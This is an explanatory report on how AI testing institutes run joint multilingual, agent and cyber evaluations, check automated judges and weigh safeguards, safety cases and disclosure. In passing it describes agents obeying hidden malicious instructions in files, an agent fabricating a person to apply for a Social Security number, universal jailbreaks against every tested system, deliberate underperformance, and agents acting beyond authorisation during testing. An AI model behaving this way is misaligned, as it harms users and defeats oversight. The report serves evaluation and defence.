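For the February 2025 exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran them all on two open-weight models. A third model marked each answer as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language checked its marks.

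Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that human evaluators judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1 per cent of the time on average and the other's 73.7 per cent. Other languages generally trailed English, but by no more than about 10 to 15 per cent. The models were weakest on jailbreaking prompts, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of them handled only about half of these acceptably. On privacy, however, English was 8 points behind the best other language for one model and 14 for the other.

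The judge disagreed with human graders on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers, 15.0 per cent of the Telugu and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin. Farsi, French and Korean were between 6 and 9 per cent, and the other four languages were at 5 per cent or below. The most common disagreement occurred when the model began with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the judge accepted the warning. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model mentioned legal considerations and explained what the sample would need. The judge passed the answer as factual, while the human grader thought it encouraged the test.

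Translation can also make a test question invalid. Canada's team, which graded the Cantonese answers, found that a prompt about copying *The Waste Land* no longer tested misuse, because T. S. Eliot's copyright expired in Canada in 2016. Helping with that request would not break Canadian law, but a grader in a country with longer copyright terms might fail a model for it.

The UK ran the hacking part on Mistral Large, using the CyBench puzzles and a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each. Members then examined the records with the same software, Inspect. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that using the same software and agreeing on prompts in advance saved much of the time members had spent reconciling results in the pilot.

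### Agents that leak data or commit fraud

The third exercise moved from testing conversation to testing agents, which can act on a request as well as answer it. In the strand led by Singapore, each agent received a task and a choice of tools, such as a program for sending email. All the tools were simulated, so no agent could affect anyone outside the test. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task.

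| What the user asks for | Example | How the agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| Something harmful | Obtain a fake passport | It refuses outright |
| Something harmless, but a file or web page contains a hidden malicious instruction | Read a file that tells the agent to send the user's money to a stranger | It ignores or refuses the hidden instruction |
| Something harmless that is easy to do unsafely | Post a list of tweets, one of which contains a password | It leaves out the secret or asks the user |

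There were 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Members also had to translate the tools, which was harder because a name changed in a task must also change in the program that handles it. Some tools failed because the names no longer matched.

The larger agent, a closed model, passed an average of 46 per cent of its tasks, ranging from 33 to 57 per cent across languages. The smaller, open-weight agent averaged 23 per cent, ranging from 14 to 35. Even the best result for any language was well below the typical result in the conversation tests. Seah and colleagues think this may mean agents are harder to make safe, though the two exercises used different models and tasks.

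The pass rates measure competence as well as safety. An agent that could not work its tools failed a harmless task even if it did nothing dangerous, and in English about 30 per cent of harmless tasks ended in such execution failures. Other agents passed by luck because they mistook a hidden instruction for ordinary text and copied it. A more capable agent would make fewer tool errors but might obey more hidden instructions. Seah and colleagues recommend separate rates for each kind of task, which would show both effects.

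English had a slight overall lead, but only because of the larger agent, and no language was consistently safest. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. If an agent were equally safe in all nine languages, its best and worst scores would typically differ by no more than about 12 points. The larger agent's scores differed by 24 points, so chance alone does not explain the gap. The agent's grasp of the language could have contributed, but so could the quality of the translation or the strictness of the graders.

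Korea repeated the tests with other models and found that larger models usually passed more often. Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation. One invented a person and applied for a US Social Security number in that person's name, while advising that such simulations should be used responsibly.

### Judges that were too lenient

Two automated judges and human graders reviewed each agent's record. One judge's ratings differed from the humans' on about 23 per cent of tasks on average and the other's on about 28 per cent, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The rates ranged from 15 to 41 per cent across languages and were generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

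The judges were usually more lenient than human graders, except in Mandarin, where both judges were stricter. Sometimes a judge misread the task. In one case, an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In other cases, an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. Human graders failed it for partly complying, while some judges passed it because it had not finished.

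Such errors do not cancel out. Suppose human graders pass an agent on 46 per cent of its tasks, and a judge disagrees with them on 23 per cent of all tasks, wrongly passing 18 per cent and wrongly failing 5 per cent. The judge will report a pass rate of 59 per cent, and a laboratory that relied on it would think the agent much safer than it is.

France found that one probable cause of the misreadings was that the judges had to decide each task's type before marking it, although the testers already knew it. France wrote a shorter prompt without this step, which should prevent some of the misreadings, and tried it on another model. Human grading was imperfect too. Graders disagreed, for example, about whether sending personal data to a doctor was harmful, and some were much more willing than others to mark a case as impossible to judge.

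### Hacking tests with the settings changed

The UK-led strand was designed to show which settings affect an agent's score. The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open-weight models, E and F, on the 40 CyBench puzzles and on 79 easier ones from the Intercode collection. Each model attempted each puzzle ten times. The testers then changed one setting at a time and analysed the results with HiBayES, AISI's statistical package.

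The choice of benchmark mattered most. Changing the prompt made no significant difference. This need not contradict the pilot's nine-point gap, because these changes were mild, such as an added instruction to reason step by step, and an agent that works through many steps has time to recover from a poor instruction. Removing a tool also made little difference, probably because the agents could do much the same work with the remaining tools.

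Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next words. Model E did worse at high temperatures, while F was hardly affected, perhaps because its other settings already ruled out unlikely words. UK AISI's summary reverses the two models, but the full report's analysis supports E as the one affected. Seah and colleagues also found that many results varied between attempts. On 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles, F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, and E did the same on 39. Five attempts removed most of the uncertainty that repetition could remove.

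The agents also ran into faults in the simulated computers, such as missing files, on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved another way, but the scores may understate what the models could do. UK AISI advises testers to try several settings on a few tasks first, to set the token limit above the point where extra tokens stop helping, and to check that every task is possible.

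The United States took no part, although it was and still is a member of the Network. None of the published accounts explains why. Korea AISI dates the exercise from April to July 2025, and the Trump administration reorganised the American centre in June, so the centre may have been too busy or had other priorities. The participants still ran CyBench with code that the centre had written.

### Who runs the tests

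Members shared the work unevenly. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists what each institute did, based on the published reports. Singapore and the UK led part of every exercise and ran models in all three. Australia ran models in the later two, while Kenya and Canada have no documented runs.

Kenya's case worries Adan and colleagues most. For the third exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, adding risks that matter in East Africa. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and set the scoring rules. The records don't show that Kenya could repeat the test without help, or that it has a right to. Adan and colleagues want each participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of an exercise.

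They acknowledge that Kenya and Canada may have chosen their roles, and that a report may leave out work that an institute did. Canada is a rich country with a funded institute, so money can't be the whole explanation. They also point out that the automated judges did worst in the languages of members with the least control, such as Kiswahili. That was true in the third exercise, but in the second the judge did worst in Japanese, and Japan was one of the leaders. The better argument for spreading the work is that if only two or three institutes can run a test, the others can't check them.

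Adan and colleagues found no fourth exercise published by October 2026. Members have worked in pairs instead. Britain and the US assessed Kimi K3 together, and Korea and Singapore tested whether agents leak data during 12 ordinary office and customer service tasks. Korea and Singapore announced their first results in January 2026 in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). Agents often finished a job correctly while mishandling the data, so a test that checked only the finished work would have missed the leak. Two institutes can agree on a design faster than ten, but their tests cover fewer languages and fewer critics examine the results.

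### From safety to measurement

Members dropped "safety institutes" from the Network's name in December 2025, after meeting in San Diego, and committed to the science of measuring and evaluating AI. The UK became the Network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK and the US had already removed "safety" from their own institutes' names that year.

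The new aim is narrower, which has advantages. Governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to calculate a margin of error. In February 2026 the Network published eight practices on which its members agreed, and the American centre's parent agency announced them too, in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists them. Evaluators should:

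1. decide what an evaluation is for before they build or run it;
2. explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
3. choose between testing a model at its best and testing it as people will use it;
4. check quality, for instance by reading transcripts, even when money is short;
5. describe each evaluation separately, including the effort they made to draw out the model's ability;
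6. make the main findings clear to readers who are not specialists;
7. report uncertainty and make test conditions realistic;
8. consider other languages and cultures.

Few testers would object to any of these, and none sets a level of danger at which a developer should stop. But an official can fairly use the list to send back a report that lacks margins of error or a description of its prompts.

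Members could not agree on five other questions. By the time they met again in Seoul in July, three institutes had published their own answers, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises.

| Open question | Answer offered by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Should an evaluation start from a theory of how the harm would happen? | – |
| What should evaluators do first when resources are short? | France: ask which decision the result could change, then start with light tests |
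| What should evaluators share? | Canada: purpose and method, but not hazardous data or ways round safeguards |
| How flexible should report templates be? | – |
| How should they test a whole AI system, as opposed to the model inside it? | Singapore: copy real conditions, and measure how the system reached a result as well as the result |

It is surprising that the first question is open, since the Shanghai framework and the EU's code both start from scenarios of harm. Some participants noted that evaluations do not always measure risk. For example, a company comparing two models for office work does not need a threat scenario.

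### The first best-practice document

The Network completed its first guidance, *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026), in July 2026. It is for third-party evaluators, such as private testing firms, and follows the order in which they do the work. It covers only automated model tests that someone else has already designed, and leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, propensity, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. It is therefore of little use for AISI's cyber ranges or sabotage tests.

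- **Purpose.** Evaluators write down why they are testing and define the ability they want to measure, including what the definition leaves out.
- **Choice of test.** They survey existing benchmarks and read some of the questions. They reject tests that are too easy or too hard, and consider whether the model may have seen the answers in training. They also ask whether automatic marking would push them towards measuring whatever is easy to mark.
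- **Protocol.** They mark every model by the same rules. They may adapt the prompt to each model if they want to know the most it can do, but should keep it fixed if they are testing the prompt itself.
- **Elicitation.** They try out ideas on two to five questions, tune their prompts on 70 to 80 per cent of the rest, and keep 20 to 30 per cent unseen for the final score.
- **Settings.** They record the temperature, the reasoning effort, whether safeguards are on, and which company hosts the model, because two hosts can serve the same model with different abilities.
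- **Scoring.** They repeat each question and compare a sample of the automated judge's marks with human ones.
- **Code and records.** They number each version of the test, start with small runs, and keep full logs of both the model and the judge.
- **Debugging.** They read transcripts to look for cheating, hidden refusals, faulty hosting and signs that the model has recognised a test.

Much of this comes from members' own mistakes. A small trial run, with someone reading the transcripts, would probably have revealed Singapore's low score in the pilot. The advice on elicitation works less well for small benchmarks. CyBench has 40 tasks, so 20 to 30 per cent would leave 8 to 12 for the final score, and one extra success would change that score by at least 8 percentage points. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions matters more.

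The guidance is voluntary, and members plan to address agents next. They need to do so soon, because the most dangerous abilities now appear mainly in agents.

### Tools and tests that cross borders

Inspect, AISI's free toolkit, has probably spread British methods further than any document. In the pilot, the institutes used both Inspect and Moonshot, a toolkit from Singapore. By the third exercise, AISI was supplying code that converted the records of hacking agents to Inspect's format, so analysts in Canada, Kenya and Korea could read runs from other countries. The Network's guidance recommends both toolkits.

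Shared software makes a test easier to repeat, but it can also carry the same mistake into every test. The three institutes found the fault in Singapore's mathematics score because their set-ups differed. If all three had used the same faulty code, they would have agreed on a wrong answer. Two toolkits are therefore useful, even if reconciling the results takes longer.

Benchmarks have also spread between China and the Network. Shanghai AI Laboratory uses two American tests, CyBench from Stanford University to measure hacking and MASK to measure honesty. AISI, the American centre and the Shanghai laboratory have all used CyBench, so it is the closest thing they have to a common measure of hacking. But it consists of public puzzles with published solutions, and the laboratories run it with different tools, limits and numbers of attempts. The pilot gives reason not to read much into small differences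 between their scores.

Western institutes have used at least one Chinese test. The third exercise took 31 tasks, about a fifth of its total, from Agent-SafetyBench, a test created by researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Most of these tasks concerned leaks of private information. Institutes in Australia, Canada and France translated them and graded the answers, so the results depended partly on a Chinese idea of unsafe behaviour. None of the three exercises used a test from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Tests of everyday harms seem fairly easy to share across borders, perhaps because they reveal little about what a government fears or can do.

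### Scientific exchange with China

Scientists from China and the Network's countries meet mainly to agree on what the risks are and what research to do. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how to manage its risks. Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned it, and China was among the 30 countries that nominated advisers for the first full edition, published in January 2025. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for governments with different policies to support it.

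Singapore's exchange is more practical. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments, who agreed on a list of research priorities called the Singapore Consensus. A second meeting followed in 2026, with support from Concordia AI in Beijing and the US-based Future of Life Institute, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). Organisers planned to add societal resilience as a fourth main research area. The new edition of the Consensus also has a companion report on managing the risks of agents, according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026). Singapore is well placed to run this exchange because it leads exercises in the Network and is on good terms with Chinese laboratories.

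In July 2025, scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met in Shanghai for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western researchers. They called on developers to provide evidence of safety before deployment, and on governments to agree on red lines defined so that others could verify compliance. Verification would require common tests, but the participants signed as individuals and could not commit any laboratory to run them.

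Days later, also in Shanghai, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The Chinese government suggested headquartering it there and emphasised development and shared access to technology as well as governance. Such a body could give countries outside the Network a say. Kenya's experience suggests that joining the Network does not automatically give them one. But the proposed body's role is mostly diplomatic, and governments that distrust China's aims may not want its tests to run in Shanghai.

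None of these channels has produced a published test that a Chinese laboratory and a Network member ran together on the same model.

### Should rivals share their test methods?

Sharing helps laboratories find mistakes. In the pilot, three friendly institutes with the same model and the same questions disagreed until they read one another's code. A Chinese and an American laboratory would probably disagree more, and each would be tempted to blame the other's motives. If they had agreed on a method beforehand, they could at least start from the same numbers when disputing whether a model is dangerous. Zhou Bowen's proposal that countries recognise one another's evaluation results would be hard to carry out without an agreed method.

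Rival countries also have an interest in each other's ability to run tests safely. An agent that escapes a test in Shanghai could damage computers in London, and vice versa. AISI's lessons about monitoring and shutdown would reduce that danger in any laboratory that applied them, and they are of little use to an attacker.

The security objection is much stronger for other kinds of information. A set of questions about making a pathogen shows which steps its writers consider difficult. A developer that obtained a private test could train a model on it to make the model look more capable or safer than it is. Details of how a laboratory detects a model that underperforms on purpose could help someone build one that escapes detection. Even allies are careful, as the White House's request to delay British testing showed.

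Canada's answer to the Network's question about sharing is that evaluators should be as open as possible about what they tested and how, but withhold data on weapons and cyberattacks and the details of successful jailbreaks. The same rule could apply to sharing with China, because a method published in Canada is available in China the same day. Under this rule, evaluators would share statistical methods, rules for checking automated judges and advice on containment.

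It is difficult to decide whether laboratories should share their elicitation methods. Two laboratories cannot compare scores unless each knows how hard the other tried to draw out the model's abilities, and the pilot's largest disagreement came from prompts. But better prompts and tools can greatly improve a model's performance, so a laboratory that shared its best method for eliciting hacking ability would also share some of that ability.

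Rivals could partly avoid this problem by comparing their methods on harmless tasks. AISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory could each test the same open-weight model on mathematics and ordinary software repair, then exchange records to see how much their scores differ and why. This would give them a rough idea of how to interpret each other's reports on hacking without sharing any hacking tests. The difference in scores might not be the same on hacking tests, since a laboratory may put more effort into dangerous tests, and some techniques for repairing software also help to attack it.

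## Judging whether a model is safe enough

A test score measures what a model can do, but the danger also depends on how well its safeguards prevent misuse and on where and how the developer offers it. An assessor has to combine all three and compare the result with a threshold.

In an invented example, 1,000 people a year try to use a hosted model to break into small firms' networks. None of them could do this without the model, but 20 per cent would succeed with its full help. The safeguards stop 99 per cent of the 1,000 from getting that help. The government will accept up to five break-ins a year.

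break-ins = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × success rate with help = 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 2

The model is below the threshold, but a small change could put it above. If a new version raises the success rate to 60 per cent, there are six break-ins with the same safeguards. If someone posts a working way round the safeguards and the company takes 30 days to close it, about 82 people get through in that month, and the year's total rises to about 18 break-ins. If the developer publishes the weights and a copy without refusals circulates, all 1,000 people get through and there are 200 break-ins.

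### How long safeguards hold

UK AISI tests safeguards by having experts attack them and recording how long they take to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on many kinds of forbidden request. In December 2025 it reported this time for biological misuse requests on two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

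The 40-fold figure depends heavily on whether a ready-made attack existed. The expert broke the first system with a publicly known trick but had to invent a new one for the second. AISI did not name the systems, which may have come from different developers. The figure also comes from tests of biological misuse, which is one of the best-defended subjects. AISI got answers to other harmful requests much more easily, and basic jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems.

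By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers AISI extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. A novice would need much longer than an expert to develop such a jailbreak, but could copy one that an expert had posted.

Expert time became a less complete measure of safeguard strength in February 2026, when AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program does the searching, an attacker needs less expertise, so testers should report the cost of an attack as well as the expert hours it takes. Strong safeguards can still slow experts down, as AISI's six-hour attack on OpenAI's chatbot showed.

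Safeguards don't improve automatically as models become more capable. Using attacks from a public competition, UK AISI found that models' scores on a science exam explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well they resisted the attacks. The effort a company put into its defences seemed to matter much more. The 45-degree law requires safety to rise with capability, and on this evidence developers have to work on safety separately to meet it.

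### What the US centre found in GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from Z.ai, shows how much a safeguard result depends on the way the tester asks.

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| 30 requests with an openly malicious hacking purpose | Refused most, even with a public jailbreak |
| 10 tasks of turning a known software flaw into a working attack | Never refused |
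| Sensitive biological questions | Answered less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones |

A competent attacker is unlikely to announce a criminal purpose, so the second row is probably a better guide to the risk than the first. The right response from the model is harder to determine, because security researchers also build working attacks to prove that a flaw is serious, and a model that refused all such requests would be less useful to defenders.

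CAISI found that public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so an attacker who used one got less help from the model. The model's good results against hijacking are less relevant to misuse, because those tests measure how well it protects its user from malicious instructions in material such as emails. A model that does well on them can still help a user who is a criminal.

CAISI tested the American models with the developers' filters on, as the public uses them. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no added filters, as someone who downloaded them would. This comparison is right for downloaded models, but Z.ai's own service might have other safeguards, which CAISI did not test. The biology test measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was correct, so a high score does not show that the answers would help anyone make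 a weapon.

### Why safeguards on open weights count for less

Once a model's weights are public, attackers can remove its refusals, and the developer cannot fix copies that other people have. CAISI used only prompts when it tested open-weight models, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models.

The most promising remedy is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less of it. In October 2026 AISI tested this on open-weight protein models. Filtering removed the targeted ability and largely preserved others, but the protection did not necessarily survive further training. An attacker with suitable data and some skill might therefore restore the ability.

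Safeguards on closed models also give only temporary protection, because the cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly and other developers soon catch up. UK AISI argues that good safeguards on the leading models still give defenders time to prepare, which it calls an "adaptation buffer". AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the leading models in hacking by four to seven months, which gives a rough idea of how long that buffer lasts. In that time, software makers can issue many patches, but a hospital is unlikely to replace its old computers.

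### Safety cases

The break-in example depends on assumptions such as how many people try and how quickly the company responds. A safety case states such assumptions so that others can challenge them. AISI uses the term for an organised argument that a system is safe in one specific setting, such as training or deployment. An argument that holds for a hosted model may fail once the developer publishes the weights.

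AISI has published two documents that show how to write a safety case. A November 2024 template for "inability" arguments shows how to write the part of a safety case that argues a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. An example from May 2025 covers safeguards against misuse. The hypothetical outline below applies both kinds of argument to the claim that a novice cannot use a hosted model to break into a small firm's network.

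| Part | "The model is not able to" | "The safeguards suffice" |
|---|---|---|
| First sub-claim | A novice needs the model to carry out the whole attack | Novices cannot get past the refusals and filters |
| Evidence | Security professionals reviewed the threat scenario | Untrained volunteers failed, and experts needed many hours |
| Second sub-claim | The test network is easier to attack than a real firm's | The company closes new holes before many people use them |
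| Evidence | It has known weaknesses and no defenders | Staff closed holes within two days in surprise drills |
| Third sub-claim | The model fails even on the test network | Nobody outside the company can run the model without safeguards |
| Evidence | No success in 300 attempts with a large computing budget | Outside experts checked the security of the weights |
| Assumption that would break it | Better tools or more computing would not change the result | No working jailbreak spreads faster than the company can respond |

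The outline shows where the argument could fail. In the left-hand column, 300 failures put the true success rate below about 1 per cent, but only for the tools and budget that the testers used. If someone later builds a better scaffold, the evidence no longer supports the third sub-claim and the developer has to test again. The argument also fails if the model underperformed on purpose.

The inability argument is simpler, because it does not matter how determined the attackers are if the model cannot help them. But this argument is becoming unavailable for the leading models. In early 2026, a developer could have argued that no model could finish an attack on AISI's simulated corporate network, but by the end of April at least one could. The developer of such a model now has to rely on its safeguards. Since AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it reported on, the developer can credibly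 claim only that breaking them would take too long or cost too much for the attackers in the threat scenario.

Neither argument works well for loss of control. If the model itself is the threat, filters aimed at malicious customers do not help. In 2024 AISI said it would sketch safety cases for this risk in models more advanced than any that then existed. Two years later its directors still saw no reliable proof that current safety methods would work on more powerful systems. An honest safety case for such a system would include a sub-claim without adequate evidence, but it would still help a minister see which part of the argument is missing.

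Developers write their own safety cases, so they can choose favourable evidence and an easy threat scenario. A laboratory like AISI is most useful as an adversarial reviewer that tries to disprove the weakest assumption instead of repeating tests the developer's model has already passed.

### Green and yellow in Shanghai

In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory sorted its 18 models into the zones of its own framework and found that none crossed a red line.

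| Risk area | Placement in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model past the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model past the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Could not rule out yellow for most |

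An official can understand this table without knowing the tests, which is an advantage over a list of scores. However, 13 of the 18 models were open-weight and already public. For these models, a yellow rating could warn people and influence the next release, but it could not change the past one.

Shanghai AI Lab's February 2026 report is more detailed but less decisive. Its abstract and introduction describe more persuasive models, agents that become less safe as they work, and several remedies, but do not rate the models green, yellow or red. The paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.335 on PACEbench, but not whether this crosses the yellow line for cyber offence.

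The missing zone ratings matter more because the laboratory also changed its tests. It added 17 harder scenarios to PACEbench, so readers cannot simply compare the new hacking scores with those of 2025. A zone is supposed to keep its meaning when the test changes. Without zone ratings, readers cannot tell whether the laboratory still considers the newest models green for cyber offence or would have moved some of them to yellow.

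### What happens after a bad result

Most national laboratories can only report the safety problems they find. The exception is the EU AI Office, which can also fine developers and restrict sales.

| Laboratory | What it can do with a bad result | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Tell the developer and ministers, and help with a fix | Many results, trends and its own incident, but not the details of high-risk tests |
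| US centre | Tell the developer and other agencies | Evaluations of Chinese models, guidance and methods |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Warn the public, and try remedies on models it can retrain | Scores for named Chinese and American models |

UK AISI also has no public risk threshold of its own. In chemistry and biology, it assesses models against the developers' thresholds. This lets AISI tell a company that it has broken its own promise, and that criticism is hard to dismiss. But AISI has little basis for objecting when a company sets its threshold too high.

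*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of British MPs, lists ten gaps in the British system that the committee wants closed. They include missing definitions of acceptable harm, no requirement for evidence of safety before release, no power to restrict or halt deployment, and too few safeguards for irreversible releases. The committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company and the public assessors disagree about a model's safety.

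The MPs also argue that the government, answerable to Parliament, should decide how much risk society accepts. That seems right. AISI can estimate whether a model would lead to two extra break-ins a year or 200, but its scientists have no special authority to say how many are tolerable.

### Did the American centre stop publishing?

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the US centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun in August to ask why (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). Taken literally, the claim that publication stopped is hard to reconcile with the centre's output. After a senator's letter discussed the halt in June, the centre published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and of GLM-5.3 in September.

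It then issued two documents that advise others on how to work and give no results for a model. In October it joined the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, in publishing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). The draft on uplift studies followed on 24 November.

The accounts are consistent if the halt mainly concerns American models. All the evaluations the centre is known to have published in 2026 were of Chinese models, while its published reports with AISI on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models date from 2024. This explanation is an inference, because the Associated Press said only that the missing reports covered "certain AI systems". It is also possible that the centre stopped all evaluations after September.

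If the inference is correct, Americans can read their government's findings on GLM-5.3's hacking ability but have to rely on a British institute for findings on GPT-6 Astra's. This is convenient for American developers, but it weakens the centre's reports on Chinese models, because readers cannot check whether the centre applies the same standard to American ones.

### Secrecy and openness

AISI has withheld its detailed results and methods from the start. In February 2024, the British technology trade association techUK explained that the institute would not publish them, to prevent manipulation (techUK, 2024). If they were published, developers could train on the test questions, and criminals could use the working jailbreaks that companies need to fix. Companies may also share more with a tester that keeps their information confidential.

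One argument for openness is that other people rely on the model too. A hospital choosing between two chatbots cannot use AISI's 40-fold finding, because the report does not name the systems. Outside scientists cannot check a test for mistakes if they have not seen it. Publishing results can also give developers a reason to improve their models, as public crash-test results do for carmakers with poor scores.

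In software security, researchers who find a flaw normally tell the company first and publish after it has had time to issue a fix. In September 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre explored how far this practice could work for AI safeguards. It suits hosted models fairly well, though a company may fix one jailbreak and leave similar ones working. Delaying publication achieves much less for open-weight models, because no fix will reach the copies already downloaded.

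It is much easier to justify keeping methods secret than keeping verdicts secret. A laboratory can report that a named model crossed a threshold, how many attempts it made and how sure it is, without describing any prompts. AISI came close to this with Zero Energy, where it published the models' names, success rates and costs. If a laboratory withholds the verdict as well, the public has to trust both its competence and its independence.

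### Judging models before release

All these judgements assume that the danger begins when the public gets the model, but companies now use new models internally well before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A tester who received such a model two weeks before its release would start after at least four weeks of internal use.

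None of the incidents of summer 2026 required a malicious customer. In a statement quoted in Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, AISI warned that capable agents can also cause harm in research settings by acting beyond what anyone authorised.

On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published proposals for the development stage in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. AISI argues that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems, and sets out the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent. The proposals follow from the prime minister's commitment at the United Nations in September to work towards principles and standards for secure development and appropriate transparency.

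The proposals are not binding. AISI wants to develop best practice with companies and other technical bodies, including the American centre, and expects some of it could later inform formal standards. Developing best practice this way is quicker than legislating and lets engineers correct bad ideas before they become rules. But a company racing to release its next model can ignore a recommendation, and AISI may not find out. The MPs' committee wants enforceable containment, and lists weak controls on training and internal use among the ten gaps it identifies.

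Maheshwari and colleagues note that AI safety laws in California and New York, and the EU's code of practice, require developers to plan for the risks of internal use. But the quality of a plan depends on what the developer counts as an incident.

American guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA defines a control incident as any significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks the operator's "explicit or implicit" limits. The word "implicit" matters because AISI had never told its agents in July what they must not do online. If the definition covered only written rules, a developer could avoid reporting an incident by writing fewer rules. The guidance also covers near-misses, and advises developers to score incidents by severity, restrict any route an agent could use to copy a model's weights, work with independent auditors, notify the government and share information publicly.

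A developer could apply the safety case to this stage too, since AISI's definition includes training. The developer would argue that the model is safe to run inside the company, with access to the company's code and perhaps to the systems that train the model's successor. The argument would leave out safeguards against malicious customers and would have to rely on tests of the model's behaviour, limits on its access and monitoring. AISI has begun attacking frontier companies' internal monitors to test how well they work, and published its first lessons in July 2026. A company should not rely on a monitor to catch real sabotage if that monitor misses a staged attempt.
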